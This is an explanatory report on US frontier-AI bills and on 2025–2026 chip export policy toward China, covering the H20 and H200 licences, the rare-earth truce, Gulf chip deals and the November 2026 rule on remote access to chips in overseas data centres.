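| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement | Likely effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
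| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Small, unless the regulator blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | Later releases |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards before internal or outside use | Could slow development directly |

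The revised FRONTIER Act would interfere least. A company that passed its evaluations could carry on at its own pace.

Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a company would need approval to release a model but could keep building the next one while it waited. Suppose approval takes one month and the best models gain 15 points a year on Epoch's index. The best public model would then score a little over 1 point lower than it would have without the wait, but scores would still rise by 15 points a year. Progress would slow only if the regulator rejected models, or if lost sales left companies with less to invest.

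The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would require tests even before a company used a model internally. This could slow development because developers now use their newest models to help build the next ones. If a company produces a new model every four months and can't start on the next until its staff can use the last, a one-month test would stretch the cycle to five months and cut annual progress from 15 points to 12. The bill would also let CAISI require companies to stay within limits on capability growth or development inputs. Hashim and colleagues believe CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

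But most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the best models improved by 15 points a year, they would gain more than 22 points in those 18 months, nearly the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

The sponsors answer the China objection in different ways. Obernolte said in July that the original FRONTIER Act would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", and stressed that it covered only the largest developers (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). He was in effect promising light rules. That argument suits the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte had not formally joined the revised version by December, so Trahan had lost the Republican who made the argument.

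Schiff treats China mainly as a separate problem from regulation. He signed the August letter, which presents clear rules as good for American competitiveness. In July he introduced a bill with the Republican senator Jim Banks to help AI companies share information about foreign adversaries who distil their models (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026)). He argues for regulation by pointing to the risk of losing control of AI and to Congress's failure to regulate social media (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). If his measures against distillation worked, the United States would lose less of its lead by releasing models more slowly.

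None of the three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act mentions China in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The omission is odd because their bill is the one that could slow American companies most. Jacobs argues that no industry should police itself and calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the answer that the sponsors leave out. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies will too, because they will have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Suppose Chinese models are 8 points behind American ones and both gain 15 points a year. If a law halved American progress to 7.5 points a year and Chinese progress stayed the same, China would catch up in about 13 months. If Chinese progress also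 fell, to 10 points a year, China would still catch up, but it would take more than three years. The strength of this answer therefore depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying, which outsiders can't measure well.

### What rivalry does to regulation

Three US states passed laws on frontier AI during the most heated years of the rivalry, and the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models started on time in August 2025, so rivalry has not prevented regulation.

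It is harder to judge how much rivalry delayed regulation. Congress had discussed frontier AI since 2023 without passing a law, and opponents of a law often cited China. But Congress has also failed for decades to pass a general privacy law, an issue that has little to do with China, so ordinary deadlock could explain much of the delay. Preemption added to the delay in 2026, because supporters of federal safety rules repeatedly had to decide whether to give up state laws in return. In Europe, unfinished standards and worries about competitiveness explain most of the delay.

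The best-supported effect of rivalry is that it redirects regulation towards security. Federal officials who rejected safety rules in general still accepted model reviews, controls on who could use a model, and tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. By December the White House had reached an accord under which leading developers would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Rivalry doesn't fully explain this shift, since a model that is good at hacking would alarm even a government with no foreign rival. But it helps to explain which legal powers officials used first, and why fewer people in Washington defended protections against more ordinary harms, such as unfair hiring software.

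## Chip sales to China as a bargaining tool, 2025 to 2026

In 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security dismissed a warning that China might retaliate against chip controls, on the grounds that national security came first. Less than two years later, the Trump administration was trading chip licences for Chinese metals and a share of Nvidia's revenue.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit just under the 2023 export limits. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next quarter. But in mid-July the government promised to grant licences. In August Trump disclosed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return. AMD, a smaller American chip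 designer, accepted the same terms for its MI308.

The deal was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids charging fees for export licences. It also undercut the security case for the controls, since giving the US government 15% of the sales revenue doesn't make a chip less dangerous. The best defence of the deal is that the H20 posed only a small risk, which the government could reasonably accept in return for something it wanted more.

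Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. On 31 July the internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a hidden way to track it or switch it off. Nvidia said it did not. The suspicion had some basis, as members of Congress had proposed making exported chips report their location. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had also said publicly that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, which gave Beijing a reason to refuse the chips. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025. The US government's 15% share would have been at most $7.5 million.

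### How the chips compare

The table gives approximate figures for the H20 and three better Nvidia chips, with 16-bit speed in trillions of operations per second. Rubin is the processor in Vera Rubin, the system Nvidia reported shipping in November 2026.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | 141 | 4,800 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,250 | 192 | 8,000 |
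| Rubin | 4,000 | 288 | 22,000 |

The H200 calculates 6.7 times as fast as the H20 but reads its memory only 1.2 times as fast. When a model answers a user, it writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the parameters the model uses from memory. A hypothetical model that uses 40 billion one-byte parameters would need 40 gigabytes read per token. An H20 can read that much 100 times a second, so it can generate at most 100 tokens a second for one user, compared with at most 120 for an H200.

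Each token requires only about 80 billion arithmetic operations. The H20 can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, enough for 3,700 tokens, so most of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. If a company serves many users at once, the chip can read the parameters once for all of them, and the H200's faster arithmetic starts to matter. Training processes thousands of tokens together, so the H200 has nearly its full advantage there.

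A policy of selling China chips for running models but not for training them is hard to apply, because training a reasoning model partly involves generating huge numbers of trial answers, a kind of work the H20 does well.

### Rare earths and the truce

China pushed back by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. Some rare earths are used in magnets that keep working at high temperatures, which car motors, missiles and factory machines need. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford shut a Chicago factory for a week because it had run out of magnets.

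The two governments agreed in Geneva in May to cut tariffs. The United States then complained that China was issuing licences too slowly, and stopped sales of chip-design software to Chinese companies. After more talks in London in June, China promised faster licences and the United States let the software sales resume. The H20 decision followed within two weeks. Lutnick said it was part of the agreement on magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip that the Americans had used in Geneva and London.

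This is unusually direct evidence that trade policy changed chip policy, since both men took part in the talks. But both also had a reason to present a concession as a clever trade. Rare earths probably weren't the only cause of the reversal, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump in person a few days earlier.

The next round was harsher. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by a firm already on it. On 9 October China added five more metals to its export controls and claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. A $200 million lithography machine would need a Chinese licence if it contained $200,000 worth of them. America's foreign direct product rules use a similar method. China also said it would review case by case any exports used to make chips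 of 14 nanometres or less, which threatened the factories that make AI chips.

Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. He and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and each side suspended its newest measures for a year. China kept the licensing system it had introduced in April, so it could slow deliveries again at any time.

China could apply pressure faster than the United States could, because a shortage of rare-earth magnets can stop a car factory in weeks, while a shortage of AI chips slows a country's developers over years. A magnet shortage could also threaten voters' jobs. But whenever either government uses such pressure, it gives the other a reason to find new suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, much as China had been funding its own chipmakers.

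From then on, either country could retaliate against new export rules on chips or metals, China by withholding magnets from American manufacturers and the United States by withholding chips from Chinese companies. Despite the truce, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote use of its best chips on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. American officials said Trump would not raise Nvidia at the meeting and that talks would focus on carrying out the 2025 trade agreement (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs and an unfinished tariff deal to test the truce.

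### Licences for the H200

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after Busan, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25% cut. The chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China and incur a 25% US import tariff (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). An import tariff avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

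In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing licence applications case by case, instead of presuming it would deny them, for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's score of about 15,800 is under the performance limit, while the B200 scores about 36,000 and exceeds both limits. Total shipments of a product to Chinese buyers could not exceed half the amount American customers had bought, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips.

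By 11 May the bureau had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million requested. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) attributes these figures to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The bureau allowed Tencent 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon says both companies have ties to the Chinese military, and officials had cited concern about such ties as a reason for the original controls.

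Few of these chips reached mainland China, because Beijing required the National Development and Reform Commission to approve each purchase. ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 chips in the first deliveries, in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Regulators wanted buyers to keep most of the chips they were allowed in Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them all. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting there, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

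Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, so some of them may also have been in Hong Kong. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped these shipments and planned no more. AsiaOne reports that she gave no reason.

### Arguments for and against selling

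Supporters of chip sales to China argue that Chinese developers who use American chips will keep depending on them. Nvidia's chips come with software that engineers have spent years learning, and a company that switches to Huawei has to rewrite much of its code. If Nvidia leaves, Huawei gets its customers and the money to improve its own chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

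Beijing evidently takes this argument seriously, since it limits imports to avoid dependence, but those limits also reduce what sales can achieve. AsiaOne cites a July report in The Information that Chinese officials would let companies buy some H200s for training, fewer than 200,000 in total, while pressing them to run their models on Chinese processors. China would then get American chips for training, which its own chips do worst, and Huawei would keep the customers it can already serve.

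The episode also tests the old prediction that export controls would push China towards its own chips. Beijing kept restricting American chips even after Washington relaxed the controls. Chinese leaders may have expected another ban, since Washington had already stopped sales of the H20 once.

Chinese companies still want US chips. They reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US export controls, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. It was unclear whether Beijing would let all the cards in, because in September 2025 it had told companies to stop buying a similar one.

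Supporters also repeat an early objection to the controls, that Chinese revenue pays for American research. Huang has valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, or 11% of Nvidia's annualized sales in late 2026. But in the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion and spent $9.2 billion on all its operating expenses, including research. It returned three times as much, $28.1 billion, to shareholders. Extra sales in China would more likely increase that payout than fund research the company couldn't otherwise afford.

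The main argument against selling is that it would give China more computing power and shrink the American lead. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that the United States had about seven times as much. The table makes a rough calculation by adding H200s to the Chinese total and holding everything else constant. It counts each H200 as one H100 because the two chips do arithmetic equally fast.

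| H200s or similar chips added in China | Increase in Chinese compute | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7.2 to 1 |
| 600,000 (waiting in Hong Kong) | 30% | 5.5 to 1 |
| 880,000 (licensed by May 2026) | 44% | 5 to 1 |
| 3.4 million (requested) | 170% | 2.7 to 1 |

Both countries added other chips during 2026, so the real changes would be smaller. At the recent worldwide growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, a 44% increase takes less than four months. The licensed chips would have helped China noticeably but still left it behind the United States, while the full 3.4 million would have removed most of the American advantage.

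This calculation assumes that imported chips add to Chinese ones instead of replacing them, which holds if Huawei's sales are limited by factory capacity rather than demand. Suppose Chinese firms can make 100 units of computing power and buyers want 300. The first 200 units of imports would fill unmet demand, and only imports beyond that would take sales from Chinese firms. Huawei's low output and the prices in China suggest that imports were well below that level. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October 2026, sellers were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier.

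The case against sales is therefore stronger for large quantities of H200s. The dependence argument might work better for cheap chips that run models, because Huawei most needs the customers who buy them, but those are also the customers Beijing is least willing to let foreign companies have. Refusing to sell also achieves less if the chips reach China anyway. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there. At an assumed 1.5 kilowatts each, that is at least a million chips, more than the bureau had licensed.

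### The split in Washington

The administration's disagreement became public in November 2026. Huang resigned on the 12th after news of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the Justice Department was investigating over possible export violations. American intelligence reportedly suspected the executive of spying for China, which Beijing denied. Megaspeed has said it takes its obligations under export law seriously.

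The next day Bessent said that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted to put Megaspeed on an export control list for months. He blamed the delay on Lutnick's Commerce Department, which runs the list (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). The New York Times had reported that Lutnick resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's better chips. Bessent also said Trump had made clear that China should get nothing above the H100, which seems to conflict with Trump's own permission for the H200.

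But Bessent wasn't asking for an end to ordinary sales. A week later, after the new rule on remote access, he said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older chips needed no further limits. The two departments disagreed more about enforcement than about whether to sell older chips.

Huang's resignation removed the industry's most effective advocate for sales and shifted the debate from lost revenue to whether Nvidia obeyed the law. *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on the 17th that the company had set up a board committee on export controls. Kress announced the halt in shipments the same day. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) called the scandal a pretext for controls that Washington already wanted. Bessent's account partly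 supports them, since four agencies had been pressing for action against Megaspeed before the scandal broke.

The board reinstated Huang on 23 November at Trump's urging. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). He said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. But he told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of export compliance (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Several congressional committees were still investigating, which left Huang in a weaker position to argue for sales.

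On 29 November Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, said that controls would be "tightened up" if it turned out that the most advanced chips had reached China. Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that he also promised stricter procedures for sales of the next generation. In *White House Downplays Nvidia Chip-Leak Risk* (Faisal, 2026), he argues that any leak would do little lasting harm because the chips would soon be obsolete. But three years after Nvidia announced the H200 in 2023, buyers in China were paying more for servers that use it, which counts against his argument.

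Trump said in early December that China should not receive two forthcoming Nvidia chips that would outperform Blackwell, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell*. His position and Bessent's remarks about older chips would resemble the sliding scale that Jake Sullivan rejected in 2022 only if officials let China buy newer chips as Nvidia releases better ones. Rubin already does arithmetic about four times as fast as the H200.

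## Computing power in third countries, 2025 to 2026

Chinese developers can use American chips without importing them, by renting time on machines in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Controls on shipments to China are therefore less effective unless the United States also influences who uses the chips elsewhere. In January 2025 the United States announced a worldwide licensing system, which it dropped four months later in favour of deals with individual governments. In November 2026 it restricted the rental of chips to Chinese companies.

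### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72% of AI compute and China has 10%, which leaves 18% for all other countries. At the end of 2025, those shares were equivalent to about 14.4 million H100s in the United States, 2 million in China and 3.6 million in other countries.

Epoch's wide range for smuggled chips implies that China's total is between 1.6 and 2.9 million, or 8% to 15% of the world's compute. Smugglers mostly take chips from third countries, so a higher Chinese share would mean a lower share for those countries, perhaps 13% instead of 18%.

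These figures also show where chips are, which isn't always where their users are. If a Singaporean company puts chips in Malaysia and rents them to a developer in Beijing, the chips count towards everyone else's 18%. If Chinese companies rented 500,000 of the 3.6 million H100 equivalents in third countries, they would have access to 25% more computing power than the estimate for China suggests.

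### The AI Diffusion Framework

Five days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained cut off. Almost everyone else, including India, Malaysia, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), could import a limited amount.

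For each country in this middle group, the cap was a combined performance score of 790 million up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. But much of a country's computing power could fall outside it:

- Any buyer could import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without using up the country's allowance.
- A local company that met American security standards could apply for its own allowance, which would reach about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027.
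- A company from the United States or an allied country could get general approval to build in the middle group. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one other country.

An American cloud company with a million chips could thus have put up to 70,000 in Malaysia, and 250,000 in the middle group as a whole. Security standards were central to the offer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that countries and companies that accepted safety and security measures would get the large chip clusters needed to train advanced models.

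The framework also introduced the first export controls on model weights. They covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's safety order. A developer would have needed a licence to send these weights anywhere except to trusted companies in allied countries. Open models were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best open one, since rivals could already download a stronger model.

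Ten EU members were in the top group and the other 17 in the middle group. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, accepted that export controls were an important security tool but complained that officials had rushed this rule out without consulting industry. Microsoft warned that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers. The risk was small in 2025, because Huawei could barely supply China, but a country planning for 2030 might still have wanted a second supplier.

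On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rules were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. It argued that the rules would burden American companies and insult dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The bureau promised a replacement only "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime the old text had not been repealed, and companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it, as the law firm Pillsbury describes.

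According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the framework's withdrawal also raised doubts about whether the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China still applied. On 31 May 2026, the bureau confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it did. By then, Quartz (2026) reported, there were questions about whether Chinese AI companies had bought high-end chips through their operations in countries such as Malaysia.

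### The Gulf agreements

Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day his administration dropped the framework. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, he and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a data-centre campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the rest to American companies building there. Each year's imports would be ten times the framework's basic cap for the whole period to 2027. The timing suggests that the Gulf deals helped to end the framework, though objections from industry and allies might have been enough without them.

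In return, the UAE agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE, and to align its security rules with American ones to prevent chips from being diverted to other countries. G42 had started to remove Huawei equipment and had sold its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024.

Saudi Arabia made a similar bargain through Humain, a state-owned AI company, which planned to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. A GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast at arithmetic as an H100, so the chips in the two approvals together equaled the computing power of roughly 175,000 H100s, or about 5% of the compute outside the United States and China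 at the end of 2025.

The UAE's access to AI chips improved again on 10 July 2026. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the country's status as a major defence partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, an American military operation. Reuters' Karen Freifeld reported that G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies such as Amazon, Apple and xAI would no longer need licences for AI chips there. Recipients still need American approval by name, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, so Washington can withdraw access from one company without cutting off the whole country.

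Construction lagged far behind the announcements. G42 reported in October 2025 that work on the campus's first 200 megawatts was under way and due to finish in 2026. Those 200 megawatts are 4% of the planned total. At an assumed 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they could power about 100,000 GB300s, or a little over 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Critics feared that chips in the Gulf would end up serving China. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, answered that the chips come in server racks weighing two tonnes, so an inspector could count them. This is a good answer to fears of smuggling, but counting racks doesn't reveal who is using the chips over the internet.

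### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

For most of this period, Chinese companies could legally rent American chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley. Whether a buyer needed a licence depended on where the chip was going and who was acquiring it. A Chinese company needed one to buy H100s for a data centre in Malaysia, but a Singaporean company could buy the same chips without a licence, put them in the same building and rent them to the Chinese company.

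The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of data for servers their company had rented there, because sending so much data over the internet would have been slow and might have attracted attention. The company had rented about 300 servers. With the usual eight chips per server, that would be 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

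The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access to chips a path of least resistance for organisations trying to get round the export controls. Remote access is safer than smuggling, and the customer can stop paying when better chips appear. But the customer does not own the chips, so a change in American rules can end its access during a training run.

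Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the Nvidia scandal, legally rented out computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Investigators suspect that it also illegally diverted chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Singapore had investigated possible false declarations about servers sent through the country to Malaysia. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

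On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau of Industry and Security clear authority over foreigners' use of controlled chips through the cloud (Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). The Senate had not passed the bill when the bureau issued its own rule in November.

Meanwhile, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The framework would probably have reduced this flow by capping chip imports by Malaysia and its neighbours. Washington dropped it largely because industry and allies objected, not because relations with China had improved. The episode is therefore better evidence than most that changes in American rules, and not just the level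 of tension, affect how much computing power China can use.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later. It covers ordinary AI chips but uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because Trump had ordered agencies to change the term.

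The main new control covers data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another embargoed country. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence. Centres already serving them had 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one or face future export restrictions. Officials will judge applications case by case.

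Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as a combined performance score of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. The group of 300 servers in Malaysia would have about three times that score if it used H100s.

The threshold stops large training runs much more effectively than small ones. A developer using 760 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months, but a run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years at 40% of the chips' peak speed. A company might rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated operators, which would suit running a finished model but not training one. If the ten sites were linked and shared work, they would count as one under the rule.

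Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, because the bureau doesn't consider them a comparable threat. ByteDance could therefore keep using American chips abroad to recommend TikTok videos. But the company also develops large language models, and an inspector would need detailed records to tell which purpose a given chip served.

Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now also need a licence, whoever the data centre's customers are. The bureau considers the risk of diversion to China unusually high in these five countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. These companies still face the limits on serving Chinese customers, so Google could equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence but would need one to rent thousands of the chips to a Chinese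 AI developer.

The rule also formally ended the 2025 framework:

| | Framework of January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New licence requirement | Nearly worldwide, with exceptions | Five countries, and data centres anywhere abroad that serve large Chinese customers |
| Cap on each country | About 50,000 H100s for most | None |
| American operators | Had to keep at least half their computing power at home | Exempt from the five-country licence |
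| Model weights | Licence for the most powerful closed models | No control |

A Chinese company can still rent chips inside the United States, because the chips don't leave the country. This is one reason the Remote Access Security Act would still matter.

### First reactions

American supporters of tighter controls welcomed the rule. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the rule would affect China far more than adding one company such as Megaspeed to a blacklist. That seems right, because a blacklisted company's customers can move to another provider, while the rule covers every provider abroad.

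The rule's drafting attracted almost as much attention. The Bureau of Industry and Security disclosed in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this before. The arrangement fits the dispute between Bessent and Lutnick over Megaspeed. It also means that the department that must grant the licences didn't write the rule.

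Morrison Foerster's lawyers questioned some of the bureau's claims about past deals. Those claims could expose companies to penalties for rentals they had thought were legal. The lawyers also expected disputes over which data centres count as linked. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment.

The US AI chip rule alarmed investors in Malaysia. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company that builds for data centres, fell by as much as 19% on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). The worry was reasonable, although a single day's low isn't a good forecast. Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 and approved 117 projects, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

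The Malaysian government reacted more calmly. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply and said the rule would give investors clear direction, though he wanted Washington to explain how the licences would work. He said Malaysia had seen no evidence of tenants illegally re-exporting chips, adding, "we cannot simply accuse". A day later a deputy minister announced a review of chip shipments with help from customs officers (Alhadjri and Zain (2026), in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Singapore's government was also studying the rule.

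### What countries give for access

Under these policies, the United States asks for political alignment in exchange for chips, on terms that vary by country. The UAE offered investment, security rules and military support, and got easier access. In the November rule, Washington relies more on threats, warning that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system. A government that is careless about data-centre tenants could therefore lose sales of unrelated goods. The law firm Miller & Chevalier observes that the United States increasingly uses export controls as a tool of foreign policy rather than purely for national security.

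Aligning with the United States doesn't guarantee good treatment. In December 2025 Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration, an American-led agreement to secure supply chains for chips and AI. Less than a year later it was on the list of five risky countries. Other governments may conclude that a general promise of cooperation is worth less than a deal that names their companies, as the UAE's does.

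Chip deals can also impose security duties that legislatures haven't passed. Under the 2025 framework, approved data centres would have had to meet baseline security obligations from January 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The Gulf approvals carry similar conditions. Protecting data centres from theft helps AI safety, because someone who obtains a stolen model could remove its safeguards. But these duties don't require developers to test whether their models are dangerous. The formal end of the framework also removed its controls on model weights, so the United States now regulates chip exports much more closely than exports of models trained on thousands of chips.

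In trade negotiations, the United States had asked that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the American market. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on 1 December that he was willing to accept this, but not any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)).

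The exemption for American operators strengthens the complaint that controls keep countries such as Malaysia dependent. A Malaysian cloud company must now wait for a licence, while Google, which has a $15 billion project in the country, does not have to. Over time this should shift ownership of Malaysia's data centres towards American companies, even if the number of chips in the country keeps growing.

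Buying Chinese chips instead is risky. On the day it rescinded the 2025 framework, the bureau warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law. Six days later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on 3,000 Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement the next day.

Designing chips at home takes longer, and the November rule also makes it harder. Foundries must presume that an advanced logic chip is an AI chip that needs a licence unless its designer can show otherwise, and the rule gives designers in countries subject to licensing fewer ways to show this. The bureau has reason for concern, because in 2024 researchers found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor, apparently from an order that another Chinese company had placed. But the change could also obstruct an honest start-up in Kuala Lumpur. In March 2025 Malaysia agreed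 to pay the British chip designer Arm $250 million over ten years for designs and training, so that Malaysian companies could eventually sell their own chips.

Most efforts at independence focus on owning data centres. India has gathered about 38,000 AI chips for its researchers and start-ups to rent at subsidised prices, and the EU is planning AI gigafactories. Ownership gives governments a say in who uses the machines, which they lack when they rent from Amazon or Microsoft. They are still subject to American export policy, because nearly all the chips come from Nvidia and its American competitors. These countries depended on American chips for commercial reasons long before 2025, but export controls have made it easier for Washington to use that dependence.

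## US–China talks and proposals to slow AI development in 2026

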